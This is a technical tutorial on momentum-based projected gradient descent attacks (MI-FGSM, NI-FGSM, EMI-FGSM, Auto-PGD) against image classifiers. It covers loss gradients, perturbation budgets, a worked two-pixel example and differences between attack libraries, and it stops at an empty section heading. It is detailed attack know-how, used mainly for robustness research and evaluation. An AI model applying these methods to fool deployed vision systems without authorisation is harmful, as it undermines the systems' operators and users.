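# Projected gradient descent with momentum for adversarial attacks and feature distillation

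## Gradient attacks and the terms needed to describe them

Projected gradient descent with momentum alters an input to a neural network, usually an image, in small steps until the network responds to it in a chosen way. Each step computes the gradient, which describes how the response would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. It then adjusts the pixels to bring the response closer to the chosen one, and moves any pixel that is now too far from its original value back within a set limit. Momentum, a running record of the gradients from earlier steps, steadies the direction of each new step.

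Researchers use the procedure in two ways. The older use is to fool a classifier by altering an image so that it looks unchanged to a person but the network gives it the wrong label. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) added momentum to attacks of this kind, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) still builds four of the six families of attack in its benchmark on that version by default. The newer use is to copy internal features by altering an image so that it still looks like the original but produces activations inside the network similar to those of a different picture. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used this method to train groups of networks that do not share the same weaknesses.

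Removing the momentum gives a simpler family of attacks with the same loss, limit and kind of step.

### The loss and its two gradients

An image classifier takes in pixel values and puts out one score per class. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total, so a network with three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0 gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and predicts the first class. The cross-entropy loss for an image x with label y is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that label:

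$$J(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

If the first class is the right one, the loss in this example is 0.41. If the third class is right, it is 2.41.

Training lowers this loss by changing the network's weights, using the gradient with respect to the weights, which measures how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. An attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓJ. This gradient has one entry for every pixel value, or 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, also computes this one. *Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks* (Chan, 2020), a set of lecture slides, explains that training finds weights that minimise J, while an attack finds an input that maximises the same J.

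The attacker wants a wrong answer and uses the loss as an imperfect proxy for it. With ten classes, a true-class probability below 0.1 guarantees an error, because some other class must then have more than 0.1, and a probability above 0.5 guarantees a correct answer. In between, the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other classes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) therefore warn in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification, though they call every image the methods produce "adversarial".

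### The perturbation budget and the projection

With no limit on the change, the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could swap the picture for another one. The standard formulation therefore caps the change:

$$\max_{x'} \; J(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, and ε the perturbation budget. Some attacks add the size of the change to the objective as a penalty instead of capping it at ε. Dong and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee that the change stays under a required value. A hard cap also makes attacks easier to compare, because the same limit applies to all of them.

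The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. Two norms are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 steps on the usual 0–255 scale. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. The two norms allow different kinds of change. Moving all 3,072 values of a small colour image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74 on the 0–1 scale. An L2 budget of 1.74 would also let an attacker turn one black pixel completely white if almost nothing else changed, but an L∞ budget of 8/255 would not.

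Neither norm matches human vision especially well. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, chose L∞ because they considered it better than L2, though they acknowledged that better perceptual measures exist. Lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, mention other sets of permitted changes, such as small rotations and shifts. Sensible L∞ budgets also have an upper limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, observe that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 on the 0–1 scale can turn any image into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label.

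An attack that moves in steps will sooner or later propose an image outside the budget. Projection replaces it with the nearest permitted image. Under an L2 budget this means shrinking the whole perturbation: if it is twice too long, every pixel's change is halved. Under an L∞ budget each pixel value has its own interval, so projection is just clipping, one value at a time:

$$x'_i \leftarrow \min\{\,x_i + \varepsilon,\; \max\{\,x_i - \varepsilon,\; x'_i\,\}\}$$

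If a pixel starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale and the budget is 8, its value must stay between 92 and 108. If a step would raise the pixel to 111, clipping reduces it to 108. If the next step brings it to 105, clipping leaves it unchanged. The budget always limits the distance from the original value of 100, regardless of earlier steps. Kurakin and colleagues' formula also keeps values within the range that an image file can hold, so a pixel that starts at 250 can rise only to 255, even though the budget would allow 258.

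### From one step to many

The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it by treating the loss as if it were linear near the original image. Write g for the gradient ∇ₓJ(x, y) and δ for the perturbation. Then

$$J(x + \delta, y) \approx J(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The first term is fixed, so the attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while no δᵢ exceeds ε in size. Each term of the sum involves only one pixel value, so the terms can be handled separately. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, where it is negative the best choice is −ε, and either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. The best linear step is therefore the sign of the gradient times the budget, which gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

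$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Suppose three pixels have gradient entries of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.01, and the budget is 8. FGSM changes them by +8, −8 and +8, for a predicted rise in the loss of 8 × 0.71 = 5.68. The third pixel moves as far as the first, although its gradient entry is fifty times smaller, because an L∞ limit applies to each pixel separately. An L2 limit applies to all the changes combined, so moving one pixel further leaves less room to move the others. The best linear step is then the gradient rescaled to length ε. With an L2 budget of 8, the same three pixels would move by about 7.4, −3.0 and 0.15.

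The derivation also explains how changes too small to see can have a large effect. If the average size of a gradient entry is m and there are n pixel values, the predicted rise in the loss is εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though each change stays small. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because the changes that raise the loss and those that lower it cancel on average. For logistic regression, which is linear before its final sigmoid, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

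Deep networks are not linear, so the linear approximation becomes inaccurate when the budget is large enough. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an Inception v3 classifier on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. FGSM roughly halved the accuracy even at the smallest budgets they tried, but raising the budget as far as 32 (on the 0–255 scale) lowered it almost no further. Accuracy fell towards zero only as the budget approached 128, when people could no longer recognise the pictures either.

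Their remedy was to take many short steps and recompute the gradient at each one. They called this the basic iterative method; most later papers call it I-FGSM. It starts at the original image and repeats

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{\,x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\,\}$$

where α is the step size and the clipping is the projection described above. The gain comes from being able to change course. FGSM sends every pixel with a nonzero gradient straight to the edge of its interval, to 92 or 108 in the earlier example. I-FGSM with a step size of 2 can take the same pixel to 102 and 104, find that the sign of the gradient has flipped now that the rest of the image has changed, and bring it back. The price is one gradient computation per step. Some versions do without the clipping to the budget. If α is ε divided by the number of steps T, the steps can never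 add up to more than ε, and Dong and colleagues set their step size this way.

Mądry and colleagues recognised this procedure as an old tool of constrained optimisation, projected gradient descent, or PGD:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\right)$$

where Π is the projection. The name keeps the word "descent" even when the attack is maximising the loss, because climbing J is the same thing as descending −J.

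Under an L∞ limit, the PGD update is the I-FGSM formula in different notation. The practical difference is that Mądry and colleagues started PGD from a random point inside the budget, whereas I-FGSM starts from the original image and so returns the same result every time. Random starts let the attacker run PGD repeatedly and keep the best result, which is worth doing because the loss has many separate local maxima inside the budget. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the runs ended in different places but at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that an attack using only gradients would not easily do much better, though they allowed that isolated higher maxima might exist.

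Papers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. The lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues start PGD at the original image, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) allows it to start either there or at a random point. PGD is still a routine test. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as arguably the most widely used gradient-based attack, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses a standard form with a random start and 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget. The original form of PGD has a fixed step size and no momentum. "PGD with momentum" usually means the attack by Dong and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues cite under that name.

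### Targeted attacks and surrogate models

Everything so far describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the network gives any wrong label. A targeted attack aims at a particular wrong label y*. It lowers the loss for that label, so the plus sign in front of the step becomes a minus:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{\,x_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y^*))\,\}$$

Kurakin and colleagues introduced a version of this because untargeted attacks on ImageNet can produce uninteresting errors. The dataset has many closely related classes, so an attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. They set y* to the class with the lowest predicted probability for the original image, which produces larger errors, such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane.

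All these formulas need the gradient, and computing it requires the model's weights. An attack with that access is a white-box attack. In a transfer attack, an attacker without access computes gradients on another network, the surrogate model, and hopes that the altered image also fools the target model. "Black-box attack" is a vaguer term. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses it for an attacker who can observe only a model's outputs, while Wang and colleagues also include one who has no contact with the model before submitting the finished image.

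An attack can do well against the network used to build it and badly against a different one. Wang and colleagues built untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 network with a budget of 16/255 and measured the attack success rate, the share of altered images that a model gets wrong. Against ResNet-50 itself, FGSM reached 49.2% and ten steps of I-FGSM reached 99.6%. Against VGG-16, which has a different design and was not used to make the images, FGSM did better, reaching 54.6% to I-FGSM's 36.5%. I-FGSM's extra steps had fitted the perturbation to the surrogate, ResNet-50. Dong and colleagues introduced momentum largely to deal with this problem.

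### Internal features

A network computes its logits in layers, each passing a list of numbers, called its activations, to the next. An image's internal features, written fˡ(x), are the activations it produces at a chosen layer l. Yang and colleagues take them just before the layer's activation function, the simple nonlinear operation that ends each layer. "Feature" has other meanings in the same literature. Goodfellow and colleagues use it for the input values themselves, and a "non-robust feature" is a pattern in the data that helps predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

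Feature matching keeps the budget and the projection and replaces the loss. It alters a source image x_s so that its internal features approach those of a target image x_t:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|f^l(x') - f^l(x_t)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

This expression uses neither a label nor the layers after l. The gradient runs from layer l back to the pixels, and each step moves against it, so "descent" is literally correct here. Other methods can solve the same problem. Sabour and colleagues had already posed it with a limit of 10 out of 255 on the change to each pixel value, and solved it with L-BFGS-B, a general-purpose optimiser for variables confined to intervals.

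They also explained why feature matching is a stricter requirement than misclassification. A class label covers a large, possibly unbounded region of activation space, so it is perhaps unsurprising that a small change can move an image into the wrong region. Feature matching has to bring the image close to the specific point in that space that the target image occupies.

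## How the momentum update works

I-FGSM and PGD compute each step from the gradient at the current image and nothing else, so one step can undo the one before it. Optimisation had a remedy for this long before anyone attacked a neural network. Polyak (1964), in *Some methods of speeding up the convergence of iteration methods*, added to each gradient step a fraction of the previous step:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha \nabla f(x_k) + \mu\,(x_k - x_{k-1})$$

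Here f is the function to minimise, α is the step size and μ is usually a number between 0 and 1. Textbooks call this update the heavy-ball method. The lecture notes by Davenport and Romberg (2026) derive it from the motion of an object with mass, and setting the mass to zero gives ordinary gradient descent.

Lecture notes from the University of Minnesota use a parabolic function to illustrate the problem that momentum solves. With large steps, gradient descent bounces from side to side and makes little progress, while small steps follow a more direct path but take many more iterations. Momentum averages out the bouncing and speeds up progress in any direction in which the gradients consistently point.

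An equivalent way to write the method makes the size of this effect easy to work out. It keeps a running total g, the accumulator:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \nabla f(x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha\, g_{t+1}$$

With a fixed step size, the previous displacement equals −αgₜ, so the two versions take identical steps. Suppose μ is 0.9. If one entry of the gradient is 1 at every iteration, its accumulator grows towards 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If another entry alternates between +1 and −1, its accumulator eventually alternates between about +0.53 and −0.53. Steps in the steady direction become 19 times as long as steps in the oscillating one, although the gradient entries have the same size.

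### MI-FGSM, operation by operation

Dong and colleagues put the accumulator into I-FGSM and called the result MI-FGSM. It starts at the original image, with x₀ = x and g₀ = 0, and repeats two lines T times:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}$$

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{\,x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\,\}$$

Each iteration begins by computing the gradient at the current image, as in I-FGSM. Momentum requires no further gradient computations, only memory for one more array the size of the image.

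The next operation divides the gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Dong and colleagues added this because they noticed that the scale of the gradient varies between iterations. The cross-entropy loss gives a reason to expect that. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out its gradient in terms of the logits z, and with only two classes their formula reduces to

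$$\nabla_x J = (1 - p_y)\,(\nabla_x z_{\text{other}} - \nabla_x z_y)$$

where p_y is the probability of the true class. At the start of an attack p_y may be 0.999, which makes the factor in front 0.001. A few steps later p_y may be 0.1 and the factor 0.9. If the gradients of the logits have not changed much, the later gradient is 900 times larger, and in a plain sum it would swamp everything the attack had accumulated before. After the division every gradient has an L1 norm of 1. I-FGSM can do without this operation because the sign function discards the scale of each gradient anyway. MI-FGSM adds the gradients up before it takes the sign.

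The attack then adds the normalised gradient to μ times the old accumulator, so a gradient from i iterations ago has a weight of μⁱ. With μ = 0.5, the gradient from three iterations ago counts an eighth as much as the newest one. With μ = 1, all gradients count equally. With μ = 0, only the newest counts, and the method reduces to I-FGSM. In the heavy-ball method, a steady gradient with μ = 1 would make the steps grow without limit. MI-FGSM avoids this because it uses only the sign of each accumulator entry.

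Taking the sign moves every pixel by the full α, for the same reason as in FGSM. It also removes one of the two effects of Polyak's method, which is to lengthen steps when gradients agree. An accumulator entry of 0.01 and one of 5 both move their pixels by α, so momentum only affects whether a pixel goes up or down.

The last step is clipping. Dong and colleagues' algorithm doesn't include it because their step size of ε/T makes it unnecessary, but any larger step size requires it. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) write it as a separate operation in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*.

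Two changes adapt the method to other settings. For an L2 budget, the step follows the accumulator itself, rescaled to length α:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \frac{g_{t+1}}{\|g_{t+1}\|_2}$$

Here the relative sizes of the accumulator's entries do matter: a pixel with a large entry moves further than one with a small entry. A targeted attack accumulates the gradient of the loss for the chosen label y* and steps against it:

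$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y^*)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y^*)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{\,x_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\,\}$$

Dong and colleagues' formula for the targeted accumulator is missing the gradient symbol in the numerator. This misprint leaves the loss, a single number, where an array should be. A targeted attack under an L2 budget uses the same accumulator but replaces the plus sign in the L2 step with a minus sign.

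### A two-pixel example

This example uses an image with two pixels, a budget of 8, a step size of 2 and four steps. The gradients at the four steps are fixed at (3, 1), (−1, 1), (3, 1) and (−1, 1), regardless of the pixel values. A real network's gradients would depend on the path, but fixing them isolates the effect of momentum. Their L1 norms alternate between 4 and 2, so the normalised gradients alternate between (0.75, 0.25) and (−0.5, 0.5). The table gives the total change to each pixel after each step.

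| Step | Gradient | Change, no momentum | Accumulator, μ = 1 | Change, μ = 1 | Accumulator, μ = 0.5 | Change, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (0.75, 0.25) | (2, 2) | (0.75, 0.25) | (2, 2) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | (0, 4) | (0.25, 0.75) | (4, 4) | (−0.13, 0.63) | (0, 4) |
| 3 | (3, 1) | (2, 6) | (1, 1) | (6, 6) | (0.69, 0.56) | (2, 6) |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | (0, 8) | (0.5, 1.5) | (8, 8) | (−0.16, 0.78) | (0, 8) |

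Without momentum, the first pixel goes up and down and ends where it began. With μ = 1, the accumulated upward gradients outweigh each downward one, and the pixel climbs to 8. With μ = 0.5, the accumulator decays too fast for this, and the result is the same as without momentum. The behavior changes at μ = 2/3, where the old accumulator's contribution, 0.75μ, exactly cancels the new −0.5 at step 2. Raising μ may therefore have no effect on a given pixel until μ passes a threshold, where a slight increase changes the pixel's whole path.

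To see what normalisation does, suppose the second and fourth gradients in the same example were ten times larger, (−10, 10), but had the same direction. The normalised gradients would not change, and with μ = 1 the attack would still end at (8, 8). If the attack summed the raw gradients, the first pixel's accumulator would be 3, −7, −4 and −14, and the attack would end at (−4, 8). Dong and colleagues remark that any other distance measure could replace the L1 norm. Any of them would keep the gradients on a common scale, but the choice can change the outcome. Dividing each of the original gradients by its largest entry, for example, gives the first pixel accumulators of 1, 0, 1 and 0, so that pixel does not move on the second and fourth steps and the attack ends at (4, 8).

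Momentum also lowers the predicted rise in the loss, which the final positions don't show. Under the linear approximation, the sign of the current gradient gives the best step, so any other step has a smaller predicted rise. The predicted rises over the four steps add up to 24 for I-FGSM and 16 for μ = 1. The lower figure can be acceptable because the gradient at a single point may be a poor guide to the loss further away. Dong and colleagues argue that greedy steps easily lead to a poor local maximum specific to the attacked network, and that steadier directions help to escape it. When they attacked Inception v3 and averaged over 1,000 images, successive perturbations pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without.

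Any advantage that momentum shows may come from making larger changes to the image. The change with momentum, (8, 8), has an L2 length of 11.3, while the change without it, (0, 8), has a length of 8, though both respect the L∞ budget. The same happens in large images. With α = ε/T, a pixel reaches the edge of its interval only if every step moves it the same way, and momentum makes that more common. Dong and colleagues mention the larger L2 change as a possible reason why their images fool other networks. Comparing attacks at equal ε cannot separate this effect from the benefit of a better direction, but a comparison that also matched their L2 lengths could.

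### What the sign function does to convergence

Polyak's method has convergence guarantees for suitable functions, but these do not apply to MI-FGSM. Ordinary gradient ascent takes shorter steps near a smooth maximum because the gradient shrinks there, while steps that depend only on the gradient's sign keep their full length. If the best value for a pixel is 1 above its current value and α is 2, I-FGSM jumps back and forth across the best value for as long as it runs.

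Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, criticise the whole family of sign-based attacks on these grounds, and *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks* adds that the theory calls for a momentum parameter that changes steadily over time, where MI-FGSM holds it constant. The remedy that Tao and colleagues propose, AdaMI, follows from a simple identity: the sign of a nonzero number is that number divided by the square root of its own square. AdaMI replaces the current square with a running average v of past squares, kept separately for each pixel:

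$$v_{t+1} = \beta\, v_t + (1-\beta)\, g_{t+1}^2, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x_t + \alpha_t\, \frac{g_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1} + \delta}}\right)$$

The small constant δ prevents division by zero. With β = 0 and δ = 0, the fraction is the sign again. With β above 0, a pixel whose accumulator has become small compared with its recent values takes a short step. The step size αₜ may also change over time. Tao and colleagues prove that AdaMI converges on convex problems, which removes a known defect, but the proof does not extend to deep networks because their loss is not convex in the input.

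Yin and colleagues had earlier based a similar attack on Adam, a widely used optimiser for training networks that also divides a running average of gradients by the root of a running average of their squares. They had to drop the sign function, because dividing an accumulator entry by a positive number doesn't change its sign, and their update would otherwise have moved in the same direction as MI-FGSM. Their attack takes steps of a set L2 length, which shrinks over the run, and clips the result to the L∞ budget.

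### Looking ahead and averaging

Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a later relative of the heavy-ball method, changes the place where the method computes the gradient. Momentum is about to carry the point onward regardless of what the next gradient turns out to be, so Nesterov's method moves the point by that amount first and computes the gradient there. If the momentum is about to overshoot, the correction comes one step earlier. The attack based on this idea is NI-FGSM:

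$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha\, \mu\, g_t, \qquad g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(\tilde{x}_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(\tilde{x}_t, y)\|_1}$$

NI-FGSM updates the image in the same way as MI-FGSM and also computes one gradient per step. The look-ahead suits this attack less well than it suits Nesterov's original method, which computes the gradient at the point where momentum alone would take the iterate. NI-FGSM looks ahead along the accumulator but then moves the image along the accumulator's sign, so the point where it computes the gradient is generally not on the image's path.

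More puzzlingly, the look-ahead jump is so small that the formula, taken literally, computes the gradient at practically the same point as MI-FGSM. Dividing by the L1 norm makes the absolute entries of each gradient sum to 1, however many pixels there are. A 299 by 299 colour image has 268,203 values, so at the last of ten steps with μ = 1, the accumulator's entries average at most 9/268,203 in absolute value. With a step size of 1.6 on the 0–255 scale, the look-ahead then moves the average pixel by less than a ten-thousandth of one grey level.

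The code in Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, divides by the mean absolute entry instead of the sum, which multiplies the jump by the number of values in the image. With the library's default step size of 2/255, the average jump at the last of ten steps could reach 18/255 if all the earlier gradients agreed, more than twice the default budget of 8/255. The library clips the image after each step but not the look-ahead point. In practice, the two versions of NI-FGSM are different attacks. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, report clear differences between the results of NI-FGSM and MI-FGSM. The imperceptible jump that comes from dividing by the sum could hardly cause those differences, so the code behind published results probably uses a scale closer to the larger one.

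Wang, Lin and colleagues also doubted that the accumulator is the best direction in which to look ahead, since it contains gradients from images that the attack left behind several steps ago. They first replaced it with the gradient from the previous iteration alone. Their main method, EMI-FGSM, goes further and averages gradients from several points along that line:

$$\bar{g}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x_t + c_i\, \bar{g}_{t-1},\; y), \qquad g_t = \mu\, g_{t-1} + \frac{\bar{g}_t}{\|\bar{g}_t\|_1}$$

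The numbers cᵢ lie between −η and η, so the points fall both ahead of the current image and behind it. By default, there are 11 numbers, evenly spaced from −7 to 7. Momentum in MI-FGSM averages over time, along the attack's path. EMI-FGSM also averages over space at each step, which removes features of the gradient that hold at one point but not at its neighbours. When Wang, Lin and colleagues sampled along the accumulator instead, the resulting images were considerably less effective against other models, which supports their doubt about using the accumulator to look ahead.

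EMI-FGSM computes 11 gradients per step, so a ten-step run needs 110, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM. The published comparison matches the number of steps, not the number of gradients. EMI-FGSM also has a scaling problem like that of NI-FGSM. The printed formula multiplies cᵢ by the raw average gradient, whose size varies between iterations and models, so a limit of 7 on cᵢ does not by itself determine how far apart the points are.

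### Several algorithms called "PGD with momentum"

In the usage that the first section described, "PGD with momentum" means MI-FGSM, with its sum of normalised gradients and its start from the original image. Croce and Hein use the same phrase for something else. Their attack, Auto-PGD, adjusts its own step size, and they compare it with a fixed-step version that they call "PGD with Momentum". It has no accumulator of gradients. Under an L∞ budget it computes an ordinary PGD step and then mixes it with the last displacement:

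$$z_{k+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\right)$$

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x_k + 0.75\,(z_{k+1} - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\right)$$

This update looks more like Polyak's original formula, but its weights add up to 1, so it averages steps, whereas the heavy-ball method adds them. The influence of old gradients also fades quickly. If the projection changes nothing, the newest step has a weight of 75%, the one before it about 19% and the one before that about 5%.

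On the two-pixel example, with the same step size of 2 and an ordinary PGD first step, Croce and Hein's method moves the first pixel to 2, 1, 2.25 and 1.06. The second pixel rises by 2 each time, so the attack ends at about (1.06, 8), whereas MI-FGSM with μ = 1 ended at (8, 8). Croce and Hein take the gradient's sign before adding momentum, so conflicting gradients shorten a pixel's steps, which cannot happen in MI-FGSM.

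The projection makes the two methods differ further. In Croce and Hein's version, a pixel that stays at the edge of its interval has zero displacement and therefore no momentum, so it leaves the edge as soon as its gradient changes sign. In MI-FGSM, the accumulator keeps growing while the pixel is at the edge. With μ = 1, a pixel whose gradient entry has been 0.1 for ten steps needs more than ten steps of −0.1 before it moves back. This difference does not arise when α = ε/T, because no pixel can reach the edge before the last step, but it does arise with the larger step sizes that libraries use.

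A smaller variation, found in Adam-style code, multiplies the new gradient by 1 − μ, which turns the sum into an average. This doesn't change the update when only the accumulator's sign is used, because the whole accumulator shrinks by the same factor. But it rules out μ = 1, the setting Dong and colleagues used, because new gradients would then have zero weight.

### Reproducing an attack

A name and a value of ε leave most of the algorithm open. To let someone else rerun an attack of this kind, a paper has to state:

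- whether the momentum term holds gradients or displacements, and how the attack normalises them;
- μ, α and T, and whether μ multiplies a sum or an average;
- ε, with its norm and pixel scale, and where the clipping happens;
- the starting point and the number of restarts;
- the loss and the label it uses;
- whether the attack returns its last image or the best one it found, as Auto-PGD does;
- for look-ahead and averaging methods, the scale of the jumps and the number of gradients per step;
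- the library and its version, if the code is not the paper's own.

The last item matters because the libraries differ from the original and from each other. The table compares the settings in Dong and colleagues' main experiments with the defaults in Torchattacks, ARES (a library from Tsinghua University), and the PGD attack in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* module. The last column gives the farthest a pixel could move without clipping, divided by the budget.

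| Implementation | ε | α | T | μ | Tα/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 16/255 | 1.6/255 | 10 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Torchattacks, MI-FGSM | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| ARES | 4/255 | 1/255 | 20 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, PGD | 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 | off | 33 |

Only the original settings keep pixels away from the edge of their intervals until the end. With the default values in Torchattacks or ARES, clipping changes pixel values during the attack, and pixels can get stuck at the edge.

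ARES divides the gradient by its L1 norm, plus a tiny constant in case the gradient is zero. Torchattacks divides by the mean absolute entry instead, in both MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM. In MI-FGSM this difference doesn't change the attack, because it multiplies every accumulator by the same constant and leaves the signs unchanged. Both libraries start from the original image. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's PGD does too, unless the user asks for random starts. Its momentum is an optional argument called "decay" that is off by default, so with its default settings this PGD is I-FGSM.

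Errors in implementing momentum can go unnoticed. Version 1.11.0 of the same toolbox, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), added a separate MI-FGSM attack and optional momentum for PGD, according to release notes reproduced by Safety CLI. In *Attack > Evasion > Momentum Iterative Method*, the GitHub user eliegoudout (April 2024) reported that the code relied on modifying the accumulator in place, which did not always work, and concluded that the momentum attack was "actually only BIM" (the basic iterative method, or I-FGSM). The *ART 1.18.0* release notes list a related correction to gradient scaling, but none to the momentum.

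Such a fault produces no error message. The attack still runs, stays within its budget and fools the model whose gradients it uses. One way to check for the fault is to run the same images with μ = 0 and μ = 1, with no random start and everything else unchanged. If the outputs are identical, the code is probably not carrying the accumulator from one step to the next. The two-pixel gradients test the update code more precisely, because the correct answers are (0, 8) and (8, 8).

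## Choosing the step size, number of steps and decay factor

Without clipping, a pixel can move at most αT, the step size times the number of steps, whatever the network's gradients are. In the four implementations compared above, this distance ranged from 1 to 33 times the budget ε. A pixel that starts at its original value needs ε/α steps in one direction to reach the edge of its interval, and 2ε/α steps to cross from one edge to the other. With a budget of 8 and a step size of 2 on the 0–255 scale, these are 4 and 8 steps.

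### How far a pixel can move

With α = ε/T, the final change to a pixel is ε times the average of the signs of its T steps. In a run of ten steps, one reversed step leaves the pixel at 0.8ε, and three leave it at 0.4ε. The first step, computed on the unmodified image, counts as much as the last, so a pixel that first moves in the wrong direction cannot make up the lost distance. With longer steps and clipping, later steps can undo the effect of early ones.

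A random start raises the minimum αT to 2ε, because a pixel may begin anywhere between −ε and +ε and so may be up to 2ε from the edge it must reach. With αT = ε, only about half of the pixels could reach that edge, even if no gradient ever changed sign. The common rule α = 2.5ε/T adds a margin, since crossing the whole interval takes 0.8T steps and leaves a fifth of the run for corrections.

Papers usually credit the rule to Mądry and colleagues, but the settings of their main experiments don't follow it. On CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), they used a budget of 8 and steps of 2. They took 7 steps in training and 20 in their hardest test, so αT was 1.75ε and 5ε respectively. On MNIST (handwritten digits), they took 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, so αT was 1.33ε, too little for a pixel to cross its interval. The exact ratio seems to have mattered little. They report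 that other hyperparameters did not make the 20-step attack much stronger, whereas going from 7 steps to 20 lowered the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%. The 2.5 is best taken as "a bit more than 2". Auto-PGD, which the next section covers, avoids the choice by adjusting α during the run.

When an experiment compares several budgets, α or T has to change along with ε. Dong and colleagues varied ε from 1 to 40, fixing α at 1 and letting T grow with ε. The attack with a budget of 40 therefore used ten times as many gradients as the attack with a budget of 4, and some of its extra success may come from the additional gradients rather than the larger budget.

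### The decay factor

The usual value μ = 1.0 comes from one sweep. Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps, raised μ from 0 to 2 in increments of 0.1, and tested the resulting images on three other networks. The success rate against each network rose until μ was near 1.0 and then fell.

The two ends of the range help to explain this shape. At μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM. If μ is very large, the first gradient outweighs all the later ones, so every step repeats the first and the attack ends where FGSM would have. The attack is already close to this at μ = 2, because at the tenth step the first gradient has a weight of 2⁹ = 512 and the nine later ones have a combined weight of 511. The sweep therefore runs from I-FGSM almost to FGSM, and the images that transfer best lie in between.

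When the decay factor μ is below 1, the momentum depends mainly on roughly the last 1/(1 − μ) gradients, which means two for μ = 0.5 and ten for μ = 0.9. In a ten-step run, 0.9 and 1.0 are similar settings, since even the oldest gradient keeps a weight of 0.39 at μ = 0.9. They are very different in a 300-step run, because all gradients keep their full weight at 1.0, while only the last few dozen have a noticeable weight at 0.9. A peak at 1.0 in ten-step attacks is therefore weak evidence about the best value for long ones. Dong and colleagues nevertheless kept μ = 1.0 in the targeted attack that won a 2017 competition, which ran for 40 steps when the budget was below 8 and for 20 steps otherwise.

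### How many steps for an untargeted attack

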